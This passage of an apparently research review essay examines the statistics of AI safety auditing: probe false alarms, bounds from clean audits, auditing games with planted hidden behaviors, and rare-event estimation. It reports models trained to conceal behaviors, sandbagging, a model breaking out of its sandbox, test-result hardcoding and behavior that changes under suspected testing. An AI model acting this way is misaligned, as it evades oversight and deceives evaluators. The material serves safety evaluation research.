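Tyagi and Heimersheim don't state how many cases the test set contained, so we can't tell how precisely they could measure a 1% false positive rate. With 100 negatives, 1% is one false alarm, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. With 1,000 negatives, 1% is ten false alarms, and the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At 0.1% prevalence and 90% recall, a probe would need a false positive rate of 0.09%, or less than one false alarm per 1,000 negatives, for half of its alarms to be real. Even a test set with 1,000 negatives could barely distinguish such a probe from one with a false positive rate several times higher.

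The results are good evidence that a developer with few positives should keep the negatives, at least when the probe will run on similar data. They don't show how many of its alarms would be real in deployment. That depends on how common positives are there and on the negatives, which may look nothing like those in the test set. Spam is also easy to collect and label, whereas the few known examples of a dangerous behavior may all come from one experiment and share features that later cases lack.

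### Detecting a harmful request is different from predicting a harmful response

A probe can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked a Llama model for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests scored the prompt 0.998, while a second probe, which they had trained to predict unsafe responses, scored it 0.069. Both scores were correct, because the request was harmful and the model refused it.

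In their main comparison, probes had an AUROC of 0.98 for recognizing harmful requests and 0.83 for predicting unsafe behavior. Similarly, Llorente-Saguer found that probes detected harmful requests almost equally well in models whose ability to refuse had been removed, with AUROC differences of at most 0.003. A high score from such a probe therefore gives little indication of whether the model will comply.

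When compliance is rare, AUROC can hide this failure almost completely. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests are harmful and the model answers 100 of those. A probe that recognizes every harmful request but can't tell which ones the model will answer has an AUROC of 0.995 for predicting unsafe responses. If it flags all the harmful requests, only 1% of its alarms will be followed by an unsafe response.

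The model's own refusals are a useful comparison because they are also a way of detecting harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compares how many harmful prompts the monitor flags with how many the model refuses. The monitors did no better than the model.

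Activations can still contain information about what a model is going to do. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained probes directly on labels for the model's responses, keeping repeated requests out of both training and testing. The probe for Llama predicted unsafe responses from the prompt alone with an AUROC of 0.983. Its AUROC among harmful requests was 0.973, which is more informative because the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognizing that a request was harmful. For three other models, the overall AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938.

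The labels came from AI judges, so the probes may have learned some of the judges' mistakes. The approach also requires examples of the model responding unsafely, which a developer may not have for the rarest behaviors.

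## What can an audit conclude when it finds no dangerous behavior?

A developer who has never seen a model behave dangerously has no positive cases for training a probe or scoring an explanation. Auditors look for such cases by running the model on many inputs and checking what it does, and they often find none. How reassuring that is depends on how many independent trials they ran, which situations the trials covered, and whether the auditors would have recognized the behavior.

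### The rule of three

Suppose a behavior has probability p on each trial. As in the calculation for probe thresholds, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If p were above the limit, the behavior would appear at least once in more than 95% of such audits.

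After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per 1,000 uses. A model used a million times a day could fail up to 1,000 of those times without contradicting the audit.

| Clean trials | Upper limit | Failures a day at the limit, with a million uses | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 10% |
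| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 95% |

The limit is not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. Estimating a probability too small to observe directly takes other methods.

The rule also assumes that the auditors notice every occurrence. If they or their automated judge catch only a fraction R of occurrences, the limit rises to about 3/(nR), so missing half of them doubles the limit. Auditors rarely know R for a behavior they have never seen.

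Anthropic's published monitoring results for Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same gaps. Anthropic reported that the monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. Some other unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but at a million completions a day, that could still mean almost 100 a day. For the behaviors it did not find, the upper limit on their rate depends on the number of completions monitored and on the monitor's recall.

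### Repeated prompts count for less

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. If failures occur at random, regardless of the scenario, the auditor has 10,000 independent trials, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%. But if some scenarios always cause a failure and the rest never do, repeating a scenario adds no information. The auditor then has only 1,000 trials, and the limit is about 0.3%.

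Most cases lie between these extremes. A standard approximation for m runs per scenario is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With r = 0.5, the 10,000 runs count as about 1,800.

According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's main behavioral audit ran 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios. If a behavior never appeared in such an audit, the upper limit on its rate would be between 0.13% and 0.26%, depending on how strongly the scenario determines the outcome.

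Prompts with different wording can also be near copies of each other. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, contains large groups of almost identical automated requests. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) sampled from WildChat and kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters.

Repeating a prompt is still useful, because a model may misbehave on it only some of the time. Thirty responses to one prompt have a 96% chance of including a behavior that occurs in 10% of them, but only a 26% chance if it occurs in 1%.

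### The limit covers only the situations sampled

Suppose a share s of real use consists of situations that the test never included. The model could fail in all of them, so the overall limit is

s + (1 − s) × 3/n

If s is 1%, the limit stays above 1% however many trials the auditor runs.

One of the models trained for auditing research in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor would learn nothing about this behavior from a million test conversations in which no user claims to work at Anthropic.

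Auditors choose inputs that seem likely to provoke bad behavior. This improves their chances of finding it, but a clean result only limits how often the model misbehaves on provocative inputs, and that limit may be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use. Different testers also try different things. Anthropic reports that an external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

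### Comparing two low rates

An audit may also test whether a new model is safer than an old one. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

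Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent scenarios needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates.

| Rates to tell apart | Scenarios per model |
|---|---|
| 39% and 3.1% | fewer than 50 |
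| 3.3% and 3.1% | about 120,000 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | about 470,000 |

The improvement over Mythos 5 is easy to establish, but the difference from Opus 5.5 is not. The percentages alone don't show how many scenarios were tested. If each model had 360, rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would differ by one unsafe scenario, eleven versus twelve. Even with 1,000 scenarios per model, a test would detect a true difference of this size only about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would report a difference between two identical models.

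The last three rows all involve halving a rate. Detecting a halving takes about 47 expected failures from the worse model and 24 from the better one, so each tenfold drop in the rates requires ten times as many scenarios. Running both models on the same scenarios can reduce the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones.

Pogorelec also reported that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. If the model acts differently when it suspects a test, running more scenarios of the same kind would measure its behavior in tests more precisely but leave its behavior in real use uncertain.

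### Looking inside the model instead

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and only one may fail later. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could therefore reveal faults before they affect behavior. It gives the example of models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, the models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. They scored well but relied on shortcuts that would fail on other data.

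Lee and colleagues argue that, for this use, a claim about a model's internals must be falsifiable, hold up when other researchers repeat the analysis, and predict behavior on new inputs. They doubt that current methods reliably meet these conditions. They describe a sparse autoencoder feature for refusal that was found in chat conversations but failed to generalize to ordinary web text.

Test inputs can also limit what measurements of a model's internals reveal. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active whenever a sentence mentions a male doctor. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, no analysis of those sentences can show whether the neuron responds to the profession or the gender.

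### How an auditing game works

Researchers need models with known faults to learn whether interpretability tools help auditors. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behavior into a model, and investigators try to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In another game, investigators who could only prompt the models couldn't identify which were sandbagging.

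Human investigators can't play the same game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent. Their benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They made four versions for each behavior by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it:

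- **Implanting.** Some models learned from 3,000 conversations meant to demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behavior.
- **Hiding.** Some models learned from conversations in which an editing model had removed any confession. For the others, training also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made the models harder to question.

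The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right. It repeated the investigation 16 times for each model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
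| Batches of replies with forced opening words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. On document-trained models with the weaker form of hiding, five interpretability tools, which read or change activations, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same form of hiding. With the stronger form, they reduced success by about 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

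Each row of the table summarizes 896 investigations, but they involve only 56 models and 14 behaviors. If an investigation's success depends mainly on the model, the margin of error for a single success rate is closer to 12 percentage points than to 3. Comparisons between tools are more precise because all the tools were tested on the same models, but small average differences between tools may not carry over to other behaviors.

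Tools can help in individual cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this behavior in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with sparse autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance. It did better with a tool that describes activations in words, succeeding in 14 attempts, and with batches of replies with forced openings, succeeding in 15.

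Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for the cheating.

### How often do the planted behaviors occur?

A behavior's rate in use is a product of two quantities:

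rate in use = share of uses with a trigger × rate when the trigger is present

A behavior can be rare because its trigger is rare or because the model seldom responds to the trigger. Auditing games mostly test whether an investigator can find the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues measured each planted behavior on 50 scenarios written to elicit it, and counted a response as showing the behavior if a judge scored it at least 5 out of 10. Every model showed its planted behavior more strongly than the original Llama did. Some behaviors, including flattery and self-promotion, also appeared in ordinary conversation, and the investigator reliably found them by chatting with the model.

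The best tools return up to 100 outputs at a time. If the model shows a behavior in half of its responses to the right kind of prompt, 100 such prompts will produce about 50 examples. If it shows the behavior once in 1,000 responses, there is a 90% chance that all 100 outputs will look normal, even though the investigator used the right kind of prompt.

The second benchmark, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), keeps both answers common by design. The researchers trained 720 versions of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule could depend on details such as whether logging was on. Each rule used one to four of ten such details and gave each answer for 40% to 60% of cases.

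An investigating agent saw ten random cases with the model's decisions, and sometimes the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cases. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their real rule and others to give a false explanation, and gave a third group no training in explanation. This comparison shows whether a tool adds anything that an investigator couldn't learn by asking the model.

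| Information besides the ten cases | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

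Asking the model worked best when its explanations were truthful. When they weren't, only gradients and relevance patching, a related method, helped consistently. Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance-patching scores depended mostly on whether a detail belonged to the hidden rule, while most other tools' scores depended more on which detail it was.

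Every method failed on rules that used four details. Accuracy was between 57% and 61%, about what an agent could get by always giving the more common answer when that answer is right in 60% of cases.

The design would need changes to work for a rare behavior. If a rule produced a "yes" once in 1,000 cases, ten random cases would include a "yes" only 1% of the time. Overall accuracy would also barely show whether a tool had helped.

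### Behaviors that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, tested interpretability tools on behaviors that had arisen without deliberate planting. They found and investigated them in four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behavior.
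3. Have the same model edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, sampling 30 new responses each time to see whether the behavior becomes more or less common.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misinterpreted the function call randomNum(10, 2), which returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's parameter names caused the error. After the investigator changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one response in 30 made the mistake.

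Each experiment became a prediction problem in which an AI predictor read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behavior. Some predictors could also use a tool that reads the model's activations: an activation oracle, which answers questions about them; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which lists active features. The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 problems about Gemma.

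| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. More tool calls didn't help, nor did having another model optimize the prompts overnight. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for three of the 479 edits that changed the behavior.

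With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. These changes roughly canceled out in the overall accuracy, but a tool that makes an auditor overlook real causes would be a poor choice for a safety investigation.

These behaviors arose naturally, but they were not rare on the prompts where they occurred. Karvonen and colleagues excluded any behavior that appeared in fewer than 30% of responses, because 30 samples are too few to measure small changes. They also counted an edit as effective only if it changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points. They say they would like to extend the method to less frequent behaviors, which would need more responses per experiment. Confirming that an edit eliminates a behavior that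 appears in 1% of responses would take about 800 responses to each version of the prompt. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take about 8,000.

### Does success with planted behaviors carry over?

Audits are easier to evaluate when researchers plant the behavior themselves, because they know the right answer, can produce as many positive examples as they need, and can give every tool the same task. Naturally rare behaviors provide too few examples for such a comparison. Zhong and colleagues add that a tool that can't recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to uncover a more complicated natural one.

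Success is harder to interpret because training can leave traces of its own. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model trained to keep a word secret. An investigator could often find the word by looking for concepts that were active just before the model replied but appeared nowhere in the conversation. In the natural cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, like the parameter names, so it didn't stand out.

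The model that favored Anthropic researchers had a similar weakness. When the investigator made it write users' messages, it wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in its training conversations. This led the investigator to the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with the weaker form of hiding. A preference that arose indirectly from varied training data might not leave such an obvious clue. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely.

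Comparing the studies doesn't isolate the effect of planting, however, because they also set different tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues asked an investigator to discover an unknown behavior, while Karvonen and colleagues asked a predictor to explain one it had already seen. A tool could help discover behaviors without helping to explain them. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that change activations, which come close to running the experiment itself.

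Some researchers question how much interpretability tools contribute even to discovering causes. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But this approach can't be used after an audit that found nothing, because there is no behavior to describe.

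Auditing games can still help to put a value on a clean result. Let D be the chance that an audit finds a hidden behavior when there is one, and F the chance that it reports one when there is none. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a hidden behavior after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − D) / (1 − F)

Suppose F is zero and an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior. If D is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean audit reduces that chance to 4.5%. If D is 22%, the average across tools for the hardest type of model, the chance falls only to 8%.

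Even these reductions are probably too large. An investigator in AuditBench succeeds if just one of ten guesses is correct, whereas a real auditor has to decide which suspicions to believe. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior, so the success rates can't be used to estimate F, the false-alarm rate. False alarms are a real risk, because models adjusted to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have. If F were 30%, a clean audit with D at 58% would leave a 6% chance of a hidden behavior instead of 4.5%.

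None of the three studies provides a value of D for a behavior that arose naturally and occurs once in 1,000 responses even when its trigger is present. If D were no higher than F, a clean audit wouldn't lower the auditor's estimate.

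## How can the frequency of a behavior be estimated before it is seen?

If an audit finds no instances of a behavior in n trials, the behavior's rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take about three billion trials. To estimate such a small probability, researchers need more information than a count of failures. They can look for inputs on which the behavior is common, extrapolate from the model's internal activations, or divide the rare event into a series of stages that are each fairly common.

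As with planted behaviors, a failure can be rare because few prompts can trigger it or because the model rarely produces it even on those prompts. Most studies vary either the prompt or the sampled answer and hold the other fixed.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, varied the prompt. They were the first to set out the problem for language models, and they built a test with known answers. They gave three small models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish text, drawing each token independently. The "behavior" was ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next.

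The true probabilities came from running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. The targets were up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and each estimation method could run the model about 2^16 (65,536) times. In that many random samples, even the most common targets, with probabilities near 10^−5, would fail to appear about half the time.

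### Importance sampling

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. An evaluator who suspects the word can draw half of the test prompts from those that contain it and half from the rest. Importance sampling then corrects for the distortion by weighting each draw:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum, over n draws x, of f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of x in real use, q(x) is its probability under the evaluator's scheme, and f(x) is 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 otherwise. Of 1,000 draws, about 500 contain the word, and each has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. The estimate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million. The number of draws with the word varies by about 16 from run to run, so the relative error is about 3%. Plain sampling would need about 1,000 failures for the same precision, which would take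 about a billion prompts.

Suppose a second word, equally rare, has the same effect and the evaluator doesn't know about it. The true probability is then two in a million. The 500 ordinary prompts will include the second word in only about one run in 2,000. In the other runs, the estimate will still be about one in a million, with the same apparent error of 3%, and the evaluator can't tell from the data that half of the failures are missing.

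In the remaining run, the second word appears with a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to 0.002, a thousand times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs is correct, but nearly every individual run gives half the true value.

An evaluator rarely knows the trigger in advance, so it is hard to choose q, the distribution from which inputs are sampled. Wu and Hilton used gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's score. One of their methods, ITGIS, samples helpful tokens more often but still chooses the token at each position independently. The other, MHIS, takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high target score, so it can find tokens that work only in combination. If either method finds no input that produces the target, its estimate is zero.

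Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, fixed the prompt instead and estimated how often a model's complete answers are harmful. They found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

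Their method makes harmful answers more common in four steps:

1. Subtract the model's average activations on harmless examples from its average activations on harmful ones.
2. Add this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes it more willing to answer.
3. Mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and return to the original model after a set number of tokens.
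4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

The estimates generally agreed with plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the comparison left out requests for which plain sampling produced no harmful answers in 10,000 tries, so it mostly checks probabilities of about one in 10,000 or more. Some published estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4, and no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm a probability that small.

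Mixing in the original model keeps every answer it could give possible, but this guarantee is weak. With equal mixing, an answer whose first 20 tokens the altered model would never write can become about a million (2^20) times rarer than under the original model. Like the second trigger word, it would almost never appear in the sample.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, demonstrated this kind of failure by changing the definition of the behavior after sampling. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a story with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same stories. The true probability, estimated from about a million plain samples, rose from 4.4 × 10^−5 to 2.9 × 10^−4.

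The method of Angell and colleagues was off by 3% on the original definition and 58% on the broader one. Twisted SMC, another method that directs sampling toward the target, did similarly: its error rose from 8% to 61%. Both methods gave estimates that were too low because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories and drawn too few of the milder ones. A developer who learns of a new kind of harm can't simply rescore samples drawn to find a different harm.

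### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling needs at least one example of the behavior, and finding one may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a random-looking 256-bit string. Searching for an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, we can estimate that string's probability as 1 in 2^256 without finding such an input.

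Activation extrapolation applies the same idea to a neural network. The evaluator runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its activations, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the behavior. Wu and Hilton's simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Their more successful version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

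1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the final activations, which determine the scores of all the possible next tokens.
2. Choose a direction in the space of activations that is especially important for the target token.
3. Divide each recorded activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b, rescaling the activations so that a and b are uncorrelated.
4. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and find the share of combinations that would make the target token win.

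With 65,536 inputs, step 4 produces about 4.3 billion pairs. Sorting the values of a lets us count the successful pairs without checking each one.

Suppose the target occurs only if a and b both take extreme values, and each does so once in 10,000 inputs. If a and b are independent, the target's probability is 10^−8, and a sample of 65,536 inputs has only a 0.07% chance of containing it. But the sample will have about 6.6 extreme values of a and about 6.6 of b. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 produce the target, so the estimated probability is 10^−8.

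The calculation depends on a and b being independent, and removing their correlation doesn't guarantee this. If extreme values coincide ten times as often as independence implies, the true probability is 10^−7 and QLD's estimate is ten times too low. The original sample would probably not reveal the mistake, because it has less than a 1% chance of containing even one such coincidence. If the extreme values never coincide, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is still 10^−8.

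QLD also requires the behavior to depend on both a and b. If it depends on a alone, combining a with different values of b doesn't help, and detecting a probability of 10^−8 takes about 100 million inputs instead of about 10,000. Wu and Hilton found that when they gave QLD many more inputs, its estimates stopped improving while still worse than those from importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was the limiting factor, because more inputs would have reduced the error from an uneven split.

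### Multilevel splitting

A third approach expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly strict conditions, and the last is the rare event, then

P(rare event) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂) × …

Five stages with a probability of 0.1 each give 10^−5. An evaluator can estimate each stage from 1,000 cases:

1. Score 1,000 random cases by how close they come to the rare event.
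2. Keep the top 100, which sets the first threshold.
3. Copy them until there are 1,000 again, then change the copies at random, rejecting changes that take a case below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the rare event, then multiply the shares that survived each stage.

If the changes make the copies effectively independent, the relative error after five stages is about 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million cases for the same precision.

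Splitting helps only if the score rises as prompts get closer to causing the failure. If a trigger word works only when complete, a prompt with half of the word scores no higher than one with none of it, so splitting would do no better than random search.

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of splitting in interpretability. It added slight noise to an image and estimated how often the explanation would change substantially while the model's prediction stayed the same. It counted two explanations as different if their correlation was below 0.4. It also estimated how often the opposite failure would occur, in which the prediction changes but the explanation hardly does.

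For one set of handwritten digits, the average probability of a changed explanation was about 5 × 10^−6. *SAFARI* reports using 15,000 samples to estimate it, compared with 11.3 million for plain sampling at the same precision. However, the published counts are all multiples of 2,500, which suggests that they include only one population per stage. The standard settings also called for 250 random changes to each copy, and checking each change requires running the model and the explanation method again. Counting those runs could reduce the advantage over plain sampling from a factor of about 750 to about three, though the advantage would still be very large for much rarer events.

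Huang and colleagues also searched directly for the worst case. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, reduced the typical probability that random noise would change an explanation on the digits from about 2% to less than one in a trillion. But the search could still find slightly altered images whose explanations had an average correlation of only 0.21 with the original explanations, compared with 0.06 before the training. Like the frost study, this tests whether explanations are stable, not whether they are faithful.

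*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) combines splitting with activation extrapolation. The method changes activations instead of text, so it can move toward the target in small steps. It scores each activation vector by the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor. Each stage keeps about 40% of 2,000 vectors, so reaching a probability of 10^−9 takes about 23 stages. A fitted distribution keeps the vectors close to those that real inputs produce.

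That distribution replaces QLD's recombination of a and b, but the shape of its tails is still assumed. In a test on 12 rare tokens following hexadecimal strings, a bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of the tokens. The heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu used by default reduced this share to 8%, and an even heavier-tailed one reduced it to zero. The method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce, and on the two-layer model it took 408 seconds per token, compared with 1.33 for QLD.

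Splitting can also work on text if the evaluator applies it to unfinished answers. Liu and colleagues paused a model at regular intervals while it wrote many answers in parallel, copied the promising ones and discarded some of the others. If two of 1,000 unfinished answers look promising, the evaluator might copy them until there are 100, each with one fiftieth of the original weight. Because the original model writes every continuation, the samples remain valid if the definition of the behavior changes. In the toxicity test, the best versions' estimates were still within about 2% of the true value after the threshold fell to 3.

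The choice of which answers to copy affects how often a run finds the behavior. On another story prompt, where the behavior had a probability of about 1.2 × 10^−5, choosing at random gave an estimate of zero in 91.2% of runs. Grouping answers by the model's activations early on and by their toxicity scores later reduced this to between 3% and 9%.

Averaged over 40 runs, the estimates from these versions differed from the reference value by 1% to 4%, compared with 10.5% for Twisted SMC and 34.7% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But the reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%, and these differences are weak evidence of which method is most accurate. Estimates from single runs were also very noisy, with a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

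### How should researchers score an estimate of a tiny probability?

Squared error is a poor way to score these estimates. If the true probability is 10^−9, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of 10^−8. A method that always gives zero would therefore look excellent, like a stand-in model that always answers "no".

Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate e:

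loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, and it penalizes underestimating by a given factor more than overestimating by that factor. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often produces.

To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate e with a × e^c + b before scoring it, so that zero became the small positive number b. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the loss, leaving out the token they were scoring. Parulekar and Liu object that this requires known probabilities for other targets, which a developer wouldn't have. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

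loss = p^(α−2) × the integral, from p to e, of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and α sets how heavily overestimates are penalized relative to underestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor give about the same loss. At α = 2, the loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito, except near zero. The table shows the losses for a true probability of 10^−9, using Parulekar and Liu's values of ε.

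| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito | New loss, α = 1.5 | New loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^−18 | infinite | 30 | about 3,000 |
| 10^−10 | 8.1 × 10^−19 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 10^−8 | 8.1 × 10^−17 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10^−6 | 1.0 × 10^−12 | 5.9 | 59 | 5.9 |

Under Wu and Hilton's scoring, both forms of importance sampling did better on average than activation extrapolation. The first row of the next table shows the result of using the best single number for every token.

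| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Even the better scores allow for large errors. An estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high would get a loss of 1.48.

Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates for the same models and distributions, after fixing a bug that had made QLD less accurate. Importance sampling now did worst because so many of its estimates were zero. The order of the other two methods depended on α:

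| Method | α = 1.5: one layer | Two layers | Four layers | α = 2: one layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

Splitting did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, though only slightly on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized more, because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on what it is used for. An auditor worried about a catastrophe may prefer estimates that err on the high side, while a team with limited time to investigate may not.

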